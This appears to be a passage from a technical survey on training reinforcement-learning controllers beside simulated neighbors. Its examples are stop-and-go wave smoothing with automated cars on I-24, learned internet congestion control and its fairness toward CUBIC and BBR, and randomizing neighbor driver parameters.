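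The design of the reward took several attempts. Jang and colleagues first rewarded a car for saving its own fuel and accelerating gently. Simulated cars crashed to escape further penalties and opened very large gaps. Counting the fuel use of the 24 followers as well, along with longer episodes, ended the crashes, but the car still stayed as far back as the rules allowed. The researchers then added a small penalty for large gaps. The final reward at each step was

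r = 1 − c₁A² − c₂(v − v_p)² − c₃E − c₄G

where A is the automated car's acceleration, v is its speed, v_p is a target speed, E is the average fuel use of the automated car and its followers, and G is 1 if the gap is outside set limits and 0 otherwise. The weights c₁ to c₄ set the importance of each penalty.

The target speed came from a speed planner, a program on a central server that estimated how fast cars should drive to smooth out the traffic ahead. According to *Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles (CAVs)*, the planner combined commercial traffic data with reports from the test cars and sent targets over the cellular network. The commercial data gave only one average speed for all lanes over 500 to 800 meters of road, and arrived about three minutes late.

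On the road, the learned controller chose the maximum speed and one of three gap settings for the car's factory-installed adaptive cruise control, which then followed the car ahead using its own sensors and safety functions. The controller received the car's speed, recent accelerations and current cruise settings, the planner's targets, and whether there was a car within about 80 meters. At low speeds it also received the car's recent speeds and its own recent requests. Leaving out the size of the gap allowed the team to run the controller on nearly 100 cars, rather than only the few that could share that measurement. For comfort and safety, other software kept the requested speed between 20 and 73 miles per hour, and no more than 15 miles per hour below or 5 above the car's recent average.

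### What lane changes do to the simulated savings

A large gap puts the controller's score at less risk in a single lane than on a highway, where another driver can move into the gap. The automated car then has a new leader, so the recording of the original one no longer matters. A sudden cut-in can also make the car brake and start a new wave.

Lichtlé and colleagues measured part of this effect by adding a lane-change model to the tests but not to the training. In the model, which they fitted to I-24 data, the chance that a car cuts in depends on the size of the gap and the speed of the car ahead. The table shows how much farther simulated traffic traveled per gallon of fuel when 4% of the 200 cars were automated than when all of them were IDM cars.

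| Test recording | No lane changes | With lane changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (mostly free-flowing) | +4.29% | +6.12% |
| 2 | +7.04% | +9.42% |
| 3 | +9.02% | +7.23% |
| 4 | +9.23% | +8.54% |
| 5 | +17.05% | +8.37% |
| 6 (many waves) | +19.96% | +15.40% |

Lane changes halved the gain on recording 5 and cut it by almost a quarter on recording 6, the two recordings where smoothing had helped most. The gain rose on recordings 1 and 2. On average, most of the gain remained, but the single-lane simulator overestimated it most in the traffic that the controller was built for. Even this test adds only lane changing to the surrounding drivers' behavior, since the cars behind still follow the IDM and never tailgate out of impatience.

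### What the field test measured

The fuel savings reported for the deployed controller come from simulation. Jang and colleagues tested it in three kinds of traffic, with 4% of cars automated. When a stop-and-go wave passed, traffic used 17 to 23% less fuel per mile, depending on the version of the speed planner. At a bottleneck it used about 3% less, and in free-flowing traffic there was almost no change. With a recording of congested traffic on I-24, miles per gallon rose by 9.1%.

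The field test couldn't measure savings in the same way, because nobody could observe the same morning's traffic without the automated cars. Comparing days helped little, because traffic varies from day to day and the Tuesday without automated cars had bad weather. The speed planner's server was also offline for about ten minutes on Wednesday and responded slowly or not at all on Thursday, so Friday was the day with the fewest problems.

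Jang and colleagues instead compared cars close behind an automated car with cars farther back. They used *I-24 MOTION* (2023), a system of 276 roadside cameras along 4.2 miles of the highway, which recorded about 600,000 vehicle paths each morning. Construction of the system had finished that same month, and its developers described the processing algorithms as "far from final". Speeds varied less close behind the automated cars, and estimated fuel use per second was lower. In Friday's slower traffic, a combined measure of the spread in speeds and accelerations was 10.23 for cars up to 300 meters behind an automated car, 29% lower than the 14.40 for cars 300 to 600 meters behind.

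These patterns fit the simulator's predictions, but they are weaker evidence than a controlled comparison. Cars near the automated ones also drove more slowly on average. A slower car can burn less fuel per second without burning less per mile, so the lower fuel rate doesn't establish a saving. The automated cars were not randomly distributed across lanes, places and times, so the traffic around them may have differed for other reasons. Jang and colleagues call their findings preliminary and say further analysis could change them.

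The clearest example of a wave being absorbed comes from a different controller in the same test. Hayat and colleagues drove one car with a hand-designed rule through a wave on Wednesday morning. Speed variance was 19.6 m²/s² among the cars up to 1,400 meters ahead of it and 9.4 m²/s² among those up to 400 meters behind, a reduction of 52%. In a lane without an automated car, the wave passed through the whole stretch. Oscillations returned about 600 meters behind the automated car, and over the full 1,400 meters behind it the variance was 5% higher than in front. This is direct evidence that one car can calm real drivers for a few hundred meters behind it, but it comes from a single wave and a controller that was not learned.

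A later paper, *Emission reduction potential of freeway stop-and-go wave smoothing* (Ji, Gloudemans and colleagues, 2026), estimates how much there is to gain, using nine weeks of speed data from I-24. For each reconstructed car path, it calculates the smoothest drive that takes the same time and never falls more than 0.1 mile behind the original. The potential cut in carbon dioxide emissions was 9.8 to 14.1% for passenger cars, depending on the lane, and roughly twice as large for trucks. These figures are a benchmark with no controller and no reacting neighbors, so a real fleet making up 4% of traffic would have to influence many other drivers to get close to them.

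Ji and colleagues also report a 12 to 16% reduction for learned controllers on field data. With no record of the same traffic without the automated cars, this figure has to rest on an indirect comparison, and it shouldn't be read as a measured saving for the whole highway.

| Evidence | Cars behind the controller | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation of the deployed controller | IDM cars | 17–23% less fuel per mile in a stop-and-go wave |
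| Field comparison, learned controllers | Real drivers | 29% lower spread of speeds and accelerations near automated cars |
| Field run, one hand-designed controller | Real drivers | 52% lower speed variance for 400 meters |
| Calculation from recorded speeds | None that react | 9.8–14.1% less carbon dioxide from passenger cars |

### What the IDM leaves out

The IDM formula accounts only for the car ahead, so an IDM driver can't change lanes to overtake a slow automated car or move into the gap in front of it. Ji and colleagues note that in earlier field experiments, drivers cut in and tailgated when automated cars left large gaps, while most studies of wave smoothing assume that the gaps stay open. Some methods need gaps of up to 0.2 miles. Hayat and colleagues' controller could switch itself off after a close cut-in, leaving the human driver to rebuild the gap.

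The basic model also has no reaction time and no lapses of attention. If the car ahead in the worked example suddenly drops to 15 m/s when the gap is 22 m, the follower immediately brakes at 6.5 m/s², more than three times the comfortable rate. In continuous time, pure IDM cars never hit the car ahead. Simulators usually limit the braking and add separate rules against collisions, but the simulated follower is still a very dependable driver.

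A learner can exploit such passive neighbors even when its reward is correct. If no one cuts into a gap, the learner can absorb waves by leaving a larger one, with little downside. If followers always brake in time, it can slow abruptly with little risk of being hit from behind. Early versions of the CIRCLES controller opened huge gaps, but that doesn't prove they were exploiting passive neighbors, because their rewards were also faulty. Still, the simulator had no cut-ins to make large gaps a disadvantage, and the researchers had to discourage them with explicit penalties and limits. The regulator with k = 0.2 similarly relies on its neighbor to do most of the correcting.

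Real drivers also differ from one another, but the CIRCLES simulator used one published set of IDM parameters for every following car. The scaled-city work varied the desired speed from car to car, which is a small step toward randomizing the whole rule.

Drivers may also change their habits once automated cars are common, and a rule fitted to today's traffic can't predict that. The evidence is still limited. *Automated-Truck Penetration Shapes Human Drivers' Car-Following Margins Near Motorway Ramps* (2026) reports that the share of automated trucks affected the margins people kept in a driving simulator. *Graph-Regularized Synthetic Control for Stable Counterfactual Estimation under Donor Redundancy* (2026) says it is still unclear whether the mere presence of an automated car on real roads changes how people nearby follow each other. Changing the IDM's parameters could represent drivers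 who keep longer or shorter gaps, but it can't make an IDM car change lanes.

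## Neighbors that are copies of the learner: senders sharing a network link

The IDM models human drivers, and much of its error comes from the ways people depart from the formula. On a network link, every neighbor is a program, so a simulator can run the neighbor's actual rule. The easiest rule to include is the learner's own, because it takes no effort to design. Copies also react at every step and improve along with the learner during training. They are the right model when one owner installs the same controller everywhere, but on the public internet a learned sender mostly shares links with programs that other people wrote.

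### How senders share a link

Data crosses a network in packets. When packets reach a link faster than it can forward them, they wait in a queue, and once the queue is full the link drops new arrivals. The receiver acknowledges each packet, so a sender can measure the round-trip time and notice losses. Congestion control is the rule that turns these measurements into a sending rate. The sender usually doesn't know the link's capacity, how many other senders share it or what rules they follow. In the notation of the earlier sections, x includes the length of the queue, u is the learner's rate and w is the neighbor's. The learner observes the neighbor's reactions only as changes in delay and loss.

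Most senders use a version of the Transmission Control Protocol (TCP). Reno, a classic version, raises its rate in equal steps and halves it after a loss. Suppose two Reno senders with the same round-trip time start at 9 and 1 megabits per second (Mbit/s) on a 10 Mbit/s link. If both lose packets, they drop to 4.5 and 0.5. They then add equal amounts until the link is full again, at 7 and 3. If both lose packets each time the link fills, they next fill it at 6 and 4, then at 5.5 and 4.5. Each loss halves the gap and the equal steps leave it unchanged, so the senders approach equal shares without communicating.

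CUBIC, the default in Linux, raises its rate along a cubic curve and backs off after a loss. BBR instead sets its rate from estimates of the link's bandwidth and of the round-trip time with an empty queue. According to *Evaluation of TCP Congestion Control for Public High-Performance Wide-Area Networks* (2026), CUBIC is the dominant algorithm on today's internet, and Google uses the third version of BBR for google.com and YouTube.

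### Aurora: training with a single sender

Jay, Rotman and colleagues (2019), in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Perspective on Internet Congestion Control*, presented Aurora, one of the first congestion controllers to use deep reinforcement learning. At the end of each short interval, Aurora computes three numbers:

- the latency gradient, which is how fast the delay is rising or falling
- the latency ratio, which is the average delay divided by the lowest average the connection has measured so far
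- the sending ratio, which is the number of packets sent divided by the number acknowledged.

A small neural network takes the last ten sets of these numbers and outputs an action a, which changes the sending rate x:

x_new = x(1 + 0.025a) if a ≥ 0

x_new = x / (1 − 0.025a) if a < 0

An action of 1 therefore raises the rate by 2.5%. The reward is

10 × throughput − 1000 × latency − 2000 × loss

with throughput in packets per second, latency in seconds and loss as a fraction of the packets sent. Ten extra packets per second are worth as much as 0.1 seconds less delay, or 5 percentage points less loss.

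Aurora trained on simulated links with no other senders, each with a random capacity of 100 to 500 packets per second (1.2 to 6 Mbit/s), a latency of 50 to 500 milliseconds, a queue of 2 to 2,981 packets and a random loss rate of up to 5%. This is domain randomization over the physical parameters ξ alone. It worked well for physical differences between links. In an emulated network that carried real packets, Aurora used nearly all the capacity of links from 1 to 128 Mbit/s, although the highest capacity in training was 6 Mbit/s. Those tests also had only one sender.

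Aurora trains without other senders, so it has no reason to learn to share. If it can take 200 packets per second from a neighbor, its reward rises by 2,000 points per interval, enough to offset two seconds of extra delay, and what the neighbor loses doesn't affect the reward. Aurora's inputs don't encourage sharing either. Two copies on the same link measure similar delays and losses, so they tend to choose similar actions. Both then multiply their rates by about the same factor, so a 9 to 1 split stays about 9 to 1. Aurora doesn't make the equal increases that close the gap between Reno senders.

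The random loss in training may add to the problem. Jay and colleagues explain that a learned controller can tell random loss from congestion because random loss doesn't depend on the controller's sending rate. But loss that comes mainly from a neighbor's traffic doesn't depend much on that rate either. Aurora may therefore treat it as random and keep sending, while CUBIC backs off.

Jay and colleagues acknowledged that Aurora might treat TCP unfairly, and warned that training it against TCP could make this worse. Aurora might learn to cause occasional packet loss so that TCP backs off and frees up capacity, though they did not test this. Losing 10% of the packets in one interval lowers Aurora's reward by 200 points, but if TCP then gives up 50 packets per second for ten intervals, Aurora gains 5,000. A learner can similarly exploit IDM cars that always brake in time. A copy of the learner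 is harder to exploit, because it can use any trick that the learner discovers.

### Measuring how evenly senders share

Researchers usually measure sharing with an index that Jain, Chiu and Hawe (1984) defined in *A Quantitative Measure Of Fairness And Discrimination For Resource Allocation*. For n senders with rates x₁ to xₙ, it is

J = (x₁ + … + xₙ)² / [n(x₁² + … + xₙ²)]

For two senders at 9 and 1 Mbit/s, the index is J = 10² / [2 × (81 + 1)] = 100/164, or about 0.61. If k of the n senders share the bandwidth equally and the rest get nothing, J is k/n, so it is 1 when all the rates are equal and 1/n when one sender has all the bandwidth.

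The index changes little when shares are nearly equal, so a 6-to-4 split still scores 0.96. It can also stay high when a minority of senders in a large group get much less than the rest. If 100 of 1,000 senders each get 30% of what each of the others gets, the index is 0.95. The index also doesn't show which sender is getting more.

### Astraea: training with several copies

In the regulator example, training beside a copy makes the neighbor's gain equal to the learner's. The pole becomes 1 − 2k, and training settles on k = 0.5, so each regulator corrects half of the error. Their corrections are always equal because they apply the same gain to the same error. Network senders are harder to equalize because each one also has its own current rate, so copies of one policy can hold very different shares of the link.

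Liao, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Fair and Efficient Learning-based Congestion Control*, ran copies of Aurora on an 80 Mbit/s link with a deep buffer (the space for the queue). One copy left no bandwidth for the others. The team then built Astraea, which trains with two to five copies at once. The copies start and stop at random times on emulated links of 40 to 160 Mbit/s, with round-trip times of 10 to 140 milliseconds. They all receive the same reward:

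R = c₀(throughput) − c₁(delay) − c₂(loss) − c₃(unfairness) − c₄(instability)

Throughput is the combined rate of all senders relative to the link's capacity. Unfairness is the standard deviation of the senders' average rates divided by their total, and instability measures how much each sender's own rate fluctuates. A sender that takes bandwidth from a copy therefore gains nothing in throughput and is penalized for the unfairness. The penalty is 0.4 for a split of 9 to 1 and 0.1 for 6 to 4. Liao and colleagues chose this measure of unfairness over Jain's index because it still gives senders a clear incentive to equalize their rates when they are already close.

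During training, a second neural network estimates future reward from information about every sender and the link. Once deployed, each sender uses only its own measurements. These include its current throughput relative to its past maximum, so copies with different shares of the bandwidth can act differently. The trained policy tolerates more delay when a sender has little bandwidth. Because all the senders' packets wait in the same queue, the same delay can make a fast sender slow down and let a slow one speed up.

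Liao and colleagues tested three copies of their learned controller, which joined a 100 Mbit/s link 40 seconds apart. Jain's fairness index averaged 0.991. After a sender joined or left, getting within 10% of an equal share took 0.408 seconds on average. It took 1.497 seconds with Orca, which combines a learned policy with CUBIC, and 3.438 seconds with Vivace, which adjusts its rate by trial and error during operation. A newly arrived sender's rate then varied with a standard deviation of 2.124 Mbit/s, less than half the figure for either Orca or Vivace.

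An independent test found that Astraea shared links well, but less well than Liao and colleagues had reported. Mazilu, Giacomoni and Parisis (2025), in *Learning-Based vs Human-Derived Congestion Control*, analyzed 6,270 data flows from several learned and standard senders. Astraea was generally fair within its training range, and shared better than the others when senders had different round-trip times. But when four copies ran at a round-trip time of 200 milliseconds, well outside the training range, the copy that started first kept far more than its share. Liao and colleagues had reported an index above 0.95 at that round-trip time.

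Fair queuing may explain the difference. With fair queuing, the link keeps a separate queue for each sender and serves the queues in turn, which evens out the shares whatever the senders do. Mazilu and colleagues found this setting in Astraea's published configuration files, although they can't be certain that the original experiments used it. If the experiments did use it, the 0.991 is partly due to the link.

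*Achieving Fairness Generalizability for Learning-based Congestion Control with Jury* (2025) presents Jury, a controller meant to stay fair outside its training range. As Mazilu and colleagues describe it, the neural network outputs a range of possible rate changes, and a separate step picks one based on an estimate of how much of the link the sender occupies. Part of the fairness therefore comes from a designed rule. Mazilu and colleagues couldn't test Jury because its code isn't public.

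### Thousands of copies in a data center

In a data center, one company can install the same policy on every machine, so copies are a realistic neighbor model. The number of copies can still differ greatly from training. Tessler, Shpigelman and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning for Datacenter Congestion Control*, trained copies in groups of two, four and eight senders, all transmitting to one receiver. Each sender's reward was

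r = −(target − D√x)²

where x is its rate and D is its round-trip time divided by the round-trip time in an empty network. The senders share a congested queue, so D is about the same for all of them. Suppose D is 2, the target is 4 and two senders have rates of 9 and 1. The faster sender's value of D√x is 6, so it should slow down, and the slower sender's is 2, so it should speed up. They can both reach the target only at equal rates. Unlike Astraea's reward, this one encourages sharing without any information about the other senders.

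When Tessler and colleagues trained Aurora on two machines in the same simulator, it never settled. Their own policy kept the link busy with up to 8,192 senders, but the shares became much less even:

| Senders | Link capacity used | Slowest sender's rate as a share of the fastest's | Queueing delay (microseconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 92% | 95% | 8 |
| 1,024 | 90% | 70% | 15 |
| 4,096 | 91% | 44% | 26 |
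| 8,192 | 92% | 29% | 42 |

Comparing the slowest sender with the fastest is a strict test for a large group, since a single sender slowed by chance can greatly lower the score. The measure alone doesn't explain the decline, though, because DCQCN, a hand-designed rule, stayed between 50% and 65% across the same tests. Training in groups of eight or fewer doesn't guarantee that thousands of copies will reach equal rates, even though equal rates are the reward's only equilibrium.

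### Fair-Aurora: three changes to Aurora

Mbrice and Liu (2026), in *Fair-Aurora*, a course report from May 2026, asked whether smaller changes could make Aurora share. They retrained it in a simplified simulator with one change at a time:

- A penalty of λ × max(0, x − C/N) discourages a rate x above an equal share of the estimated capacity C among N senders.
- Two extra inputs estimate the number of competing senders and Aurora's own share of the capacity.
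- A higher penalty for lost packets makes Aurora back off sooner.

The study did not include training with several learning copies. In 50 test episodes, each modified version of Aurora shared a link with one unmodified Aurora after a head start of 50 intervals. A second test replaced the unmodified Aurora with CUBIC. The table gives the best setting for each change.

| Version of Aurora | Jain's index beside plain Aurora | Its rate / plain Aurora's rate (Mbit/s) | Its rate relative to CUBIC's | Throughput CUBIC lost compared with running alone |
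|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 0.901 | not reported | 9.5 times | 24% |
| Penalty above equal share (λ = 2) | 0.876 | 2.3 / 1.3 | 13.0 times | 33% |
| Extra inputs | 0.863 | 2.3 / 1.2 | 11.4 times | 28% |
| Loss weight of 8,000 instead of 2,000 | 0.873 | 1.3 / 2.2 | 5.2 times | 12% |

Two unmodified copies scored higher for fairness than any of the three modified versions. Among the modified versions, the one with a penalty for exceeding an equal share scored highest, and Mbrice and Liu conclude that this penalty gives the best fairness. The differences are small compared with the variation between episodes, and each version comes from a single training run, so the evidence doesn't show that any of the changes improved sharing with Aurora. Stronger settings could make sharing less fair. With λ = 5, the index fell to 0.638, and the modified sender took 3.1 Mbit/s and left 0.4 Mbit/s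 for the other sender.

The score of 0.901 for unmodified copies also conflicts with Liao and colleagues' finding that one copy takes the whole link. Mbrice and Liu suggest that random loss of up to 5% during training made their version of Aurora more cautious. That is doubtful, because Jay and colleagues trained the original with the same range of loss. Link speed may matter more, since Liao and colleagues used a much faster link than any in Aurora's training.

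The version that scored highest beside another Aurora had the largest throughput imbalance with CUBIC, while the version with the higher loss penalty roughly halved that imbalance. The ranking beside one kind of neighbor therefore did not hold beside the other. The ratios probably overstate how much throughput Aurora took from CUBIC. CUBIC lost only about a quarter of its throughput to the unmodified Aurora and still ended up far behind it, which suggests that CUBIC was already slow on these links when it ran alone. Random loss may be the reason, because CUBIC treats every loss as congestion.

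### Copies beside CUBIC and BBR

Agarwal, Arun and Seshan describe in *FRCC* how senders can share a link fairly without exchanging messages, by encoding the fair rate in a congestion signal. Reno's throughput, for example, is proportional to 1/√(loss rate), so two Reno senders with the same loss rate get the same throughput. Copies of a learned policy can also share fairly because they respond to delay and loss in the same way. A sender with a different rule can choose a different rate at the same delay.

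The regulator trained beside a copy has a similar weakness. Its gain of 0.5 is ideal when the other regulator also has a gain of 0.5. A regulator with a gain of 1.6 settles on its own, with a pole of −0.6, but when the two run together the pole is −1.1 and the error grows.

Many evaluations test a learned scheme only alongside copies of itself. *A Reinforcement Learning Framework for Application-Specific TCP Congestion-Control* (2025), for example, reports Jain's index values close to 1 in three network layouts, all among senders that used the same learned scheme for the same objective. These results are weak evidence of how the scheme would share a link with CUBIC.

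Mazilu and colleagues tested learned senders against CUBIC and found that the outcome depended heavily on buffer size, which they measured as a multiple of the data that fills the link for one round trip. With a multiple of 4 and a round-trip time above 60 milliseconds, CUBIC took almost all the bandwidth from Astraea. CUBIC keeps speeding up until the buffer overflows, while Astraea slows down as the delay grows. Slowing down works among copies of Astraea because the others slow down too. With a multiple of 0.2, the delay never grew enough to make Astraea slow down, and in a test with several CUBIC senders, Astraea got at least ten times their average throughput.

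With a medium buffer, Orca dominated CUBIC when Orca started first but shared the link fairly when CUBIC started first. Mazilu and colleagues attribute this to Orca's reliance on the lowest delay and highest bandwidth it has measured. If CUBIC has already filled the link, Orca never measures either one correctly. A neighbor can therefore change the congestion and also distort the measurements a learner uses to estimate it.

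Sage learned from recordings of existing algorithms, some of them competing with CUBIC, but it still shared bandwidth unevenly with CUBIC. Within its training range, Sage gave up most of the bandwidth to a single CUBIC sender, but it became more aggressive as more CUBIC senders joined. Training with a broader mix of partners, which a later section covers, might help. Unfairness toward CUBIC isn't specific to learned controllers, since the third version of BBR, a standard algorithm, dominated CUBIC when buffers were small or medium.

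Senders that share a link evenly with copies of themselves can still lose bandwidth to a different algorithm. In *CCA Reimagined*, Qin, Wang and Shangguan (2026) used GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, to set the sending rate from recent network measurements. The model followed written instructions and had not been trained alongside copies of itself. Three such senders converged to nearly equal rates. When BBR replaced one of them on a link with rapidly changing capacity, BBR took 66% of the bandwidth and the other two got 22% and 11%. Instructing the model to send more aggressively when other senders seemed to be crowding it out reduced BBR's share to 50%, with only a slight increase in delay.

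Qin and colleagues found that a drop in the link's capacity and the arrival of a competitor look almost the same to a sender, because delay rises and throughput falls in both cases. Slowing down is the right response to a drop in capacity, but it lets an aggressive competitor take the bandwidth.

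## Randomizing the parameters of a neighbor's control rule

A learner that trains beside one neighbor, whether an IDM car or a copy of itself, practices with only one style of reaction. Applying domain randomization to the neighbor as well as to the physics can widen that practice. The simulator keeps the neighbor's rule g fixed and draws the rule's parameters φ at random.

### The algorithm

1. Choose a rule for the neighbors, such as the IDM.
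2. Choose a distribution over φ, such as preferred time gaps between 0.5 and 1.5 seconds.
3. At the start of each training episode, draw φ for each neighbor. The learner doesn't receive these values.
4. Run the episode, with each neighbor reacting to the learner according to its own version of the rule.
5. Adjust the policy to increase its reward, then return to step 3.

*Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* (2025) describes the same procedure for physical parameters. Here, the policy learns to maximize its average reward over the draws of φ.

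In the regulator example, φ is the neighbor's gain k_n. Suppose the simulator draws k_n uniformly between 0 and 1.2 and training penalizes the squared error. The learner then settles on k = 0.4, which places the pole between 0.6 and −0.6. The table shows how many steps an error takes to fall below 1% of its initial size, depending on how the learner trained and which neighbor it later works beside.

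| Neighbor in training | Learner's gain k | Beside k_n = 0 | Beside k_n = 0.8 | Beside k_n = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 1 | 1 | 21 | Error grows |
| Gain of 0.8 | 0.2 | 21 | 1 | 6 |
| Copy of the learner | 0.5 | 7 | 4 | 13 |
| Gain drawn from 0 to 1.2 | 0.4 | 10 | 3 | 10 |

The randomized learner is never the fastest, but its slowest result is better than that of any other learner.

### How often to draw, and for which neighbors

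Drawing φ once per episode keeps each neighbor's control rule fixed, so a learner with memory can infer from the first few reactions what kind of neighbor it has. Redrawing φ at every step prevents this and can also hide instability. A learner with k = 1 has a pole of −k_n, so its errors grow whenever k_n is above 1, which happens in one draw out of six. If the simulator redraws k_n at every step, gains above 1 rarely persist, and the average squared error roughly halves at each step. The policy therefore looks safe in training but fails beside a real neighbor whose gain stays at 1.2.

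Redrawing during an episode makes sense for events that happen suddenly in real life. In *DriveZero* (2026), a study of learned driving, the simulator gives each car ahead of the learner a 3% chance of being marked as a possible emergency braker. Five times a second, each marked car has a 5% chance of braking hard until it stops. A marked car brakes after about four seconds on average, but the learner can't predict at the start of the episode when it will brake.

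According to *On Globally Optimal Stochastic Policy Gradient Methods for Domain Randomized LQR Synthesis* (2026), domain randomization usually draws new parameters for each episode. The learner therefore can't specialize in a short list of cases. An older approach from robust control draws one set of systems before the design begins.

With several neighbors, the simulator can draw φ separately for each one or once for all of them. Separate draws are common in driving research. *Learning Direct Control Policies with Flow Matching for Autonomous Driving* (2026) independently draws each simulated driver's desired speed, aggressiveness and assertiveness when merging. *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* (2026) gives each surrounding car one of three driving styles at random.

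When a simulator draws each neighbor's parameters separately, the differences tend to cancel out. If ten regulators each have a gain drawn uniformly between 0 and 0.1, their combined gain can range from 0 to 1 but falls between 0.3 and 0.7 in about 97% of episodes. The learner almost never trains beside ten regulators that all have high gains or all have low gains. Real neighbors can vary together, because one manufacturer may have supplied all ten regulators, or because snow makes every driver slower at once. A simulator can represent both shared and individual variation by drawing an average for each episode and then a deviation from it for each neighbor.

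### Randomized traffic in merging and freeway driving

Lin, Xie and Liu (2024), in *Autonomous Vehicle Decision and Control through Reinforcement Learning with Traffic Flow Randomization*, tested the method in SUMO, an open-source traffic simulator. The surrounding cars followed the IDM and a separate rule for changing lanes. Each car received its own draw of seven parameters when it entered the road:

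| Parameter | Default | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Acceleration exponent δ | 4 | 3.5 to 4.5 |
| Preferred time gap T | 1 s | 0.5 to 1.5 s |
| Maximum acceleration | 2.6 m/s² | 1.8 to 3.4 m/s² |
| Maximum braking | 4.5 m/s² | 3.5 to 5.5 m/s² |
| Maximum speed | 8.33 m/s | 7.33 to 9.33 m/s |
| Eagerness to change lanes for speed | 1 | 0 to 100 |
| Assertiveness when changing lanes | 1 | 1 to 5 |

The parameter values followed normal distributions centered on the middle of each range, with 99.7% of values inside the range. For the five car-following parameters, the middle is the default value. Eagerness to change lanes, however, averages 50 in the randomized traffic, compared with a default of 1, so these drivers are more eager to change lanes on average as well as more varied.

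The learner had two tasks. In the merging task, it controlled its acceleration while joining a main road from a ramp. In the freeway task, it drove along a straight two-lane road 1,000 meters long and could also change lanes. Lin and colleagues trained one policy in default traffic, one in randomized traffic and one in LimSim, a more elaborate simulator in which cars near the learner plan a new path every half second. They then tested each policy for 1,000 episodes in each kind of traffic. An episode without a collision counted as a success.

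| Training traffic | Merging, default | Merging, LimSim | Merging, randomized | Freeway, default | Freeway, LimSim | Freeway, randomized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 98.5% | 95.2% | 56.0% | 100% | 98.9% | 80.4% |
| LimSim | 76.4% | 97.5% | 66.7% | 99.7% | 99.6% | 89.0% |
| Randomized | 91.6% | 98.2% | 99.3% | 100% | 99.9% | 99.4% |

The largest difference, 56.0% against 99.3%, comes from a test that favors the randomized policy, because that policy trained in the same randomized traffic. LimSim is a fairer comparison because neither policy trained in it. Randomization reduced failures there from 48 to 18 per 1,000 merges and from 11 to 1 per 1,000 freeway trips. In default traffic, however, the randomized policy failed in 8.4% of merges, compared with 1.5% for the default policy, which trained there.

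In the LimSim merges, the randomized policy had the fewest collisions but also the lowest average reward. The reward penalizes jerky driving, stopping and making the car behind brake, so the policy probably did worse on some of these.

Randomization helped most in denser traffic, even though the training didn't vary the density. When Lin and colleagues raised the rate at which LimSim cars entered the freeway from 0.14 to 0.20 per second, the default policy's success rate fell from 98.9% to 66.5%. The randomized policy stayed at 99.8% or above while driving 3 to 4% slower. A similar increase in merging lowered the default policy's success rate from 95.9% to 91.9%, while the randomized policy's rate stayed above 98%.

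Maximum speed was the most important parameter to randomize. Keeping it fixed while randomizing the rest lowered the success rate for merging in randomized traffic from 99.3% to 65.0%. Fixing any other car-following parameter left the rate at 92.5% or higher. A likely reason is that cars with the same top speed keep steady gaps on an open road, while different top speeds make the gaps open and close. In LimSim, the policy trained without randomized top speeds succeeded in 93.7% of merges, no better than the policy trained without any randomization.

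These results show that randomized IDM traffic can prepare a policy for a simulator built on a different rule, but not how the policy would do among real drivers. Lin and colleagues call LimSim "high-fidelity" because its traffic statistics resemble those of a real dataset, and they leave tests in a real car to future work. Their tables also don't show how much the results vary between training runs.

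### Later tests with other driver models

In *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility*, Jiang, Kulic and colleagues (2026) tested whether a policy should train with the same kind of neighbor it will meet later. They built eight kinds of simulated driver. Six were fitted to recordings from German motorways: three combined a car-following formula (the IDM in one case) with a lane-changing rule, and three were neural networks. The other two chose random accelerations at every step. The team trained policies with each kind of driver and tested them with all eight. For the tests, they fitted the six to separate recordings.

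Policies trained with one kind of driver were often outperformed in that driver's traffic by policies trained with another kind. In IDM traffic, the policy trained with IDM cars earned an average reward of 26.9, and policies trained with five of the other kinds all earned more. Policies trained with neural-network drivers also did fairly well among formula-based drivers, but policies trained with formula-based drivers did less well among neural-network ones. The network drivers imitated people poorly, crashing in 45 to 63% of their own simulations. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the network drivers' difficult behavior made the policies trained with them more robust.

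The two random drivers crashed even more but produced poor policies, so difficulty alone wasn't enough. A random driver gives the learner nothing to anticipate, much like a regulator whose gain changes at every step. Training lasted only 40,000 steps, however, with three runs per driver, so some of the differences may reflect how quickly a policy learns rather than how good it can become.

*Sim2Signal* (Al Rafi, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) found less consistent benefits for learned traffic lights, whose neighbors are the drivers. Policies trained in one traffic simulator and then ran in a second, which stood in for the real world and simulated driving in rain, in snow or with loaded vehicles. Randomization drew values for five driver and vehicle parameters in each episode. The preferred time gap, for example, ranged from 0.5 to 5 seconds. The alternative method estimated the same five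 parameters from up to 100 episodes in the second simulator. On average, both methods recovered about the same share of the performance lost in the move to the second simulator, but neither helped on every road network.

### Setting the ranges

The simplest method is to set the ranges by hand, using published measurements or a margin around the default values, but designers can easily misjudge which neighbors are difficult. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues, 2026) tested five driving planners among aggressive, normal and cautious simulated cars, and all five scored lowest among the cautious ones. A planner scored points only if it reached its goal, so slow cars in its way may have been a bigger problem than aggressive ones. A range that extends only toward aggressive drivers would leave out these cautious cars.

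Automatic domain randomization, which Akkaya and colleagues used for the Rubik's cube, widens each parameter's range as the learner improves. Training starts with a single value for each parameter. The software regularly sets one parameter to the edge of its range and measures the learner's performance there. The edge moves outward if the learner does well and back if it does badly. *Isaac Lab* (2025), a simulator for robot training, includes this method.

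With this method, the learner's ability determines the final range, regardless of how real neighbors behave. Suppose the test requires a regulator to remove at least 40% of the error at every step. A learner with a single fixed gain can pass only if the range of k_n is at most 1.2 wide. If the range grows evenly from a starting value of 0.8, it stops at 0.2 to 1.4. A real neighbor that doesn't react at all (k_n = 0) is outside that range, however long the training lasts.

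Other methods fit the distribution to data from the real system. He and Xu describe two, SimOpt and BayRn. SimOpt adjusts the distribution until simulated runs match real ones, and doesn't need a reward measured in the real world. BayRn trains a policy on each distribution it tries and uses the policies' real-world scores to choose the next one. *How Should a Simulation-to-Reality Transfer Budget Be Spent?* (Rizvi and Tomar, 2026) describes a third method, DROPO, which fits the distribution to a limited set of existing recordings. Language models can also propose ranges. He and Xu report that one such system, DrEureka, matched pipelines designed by people, but they consider it an open question whether this would work for safety-critical choices.

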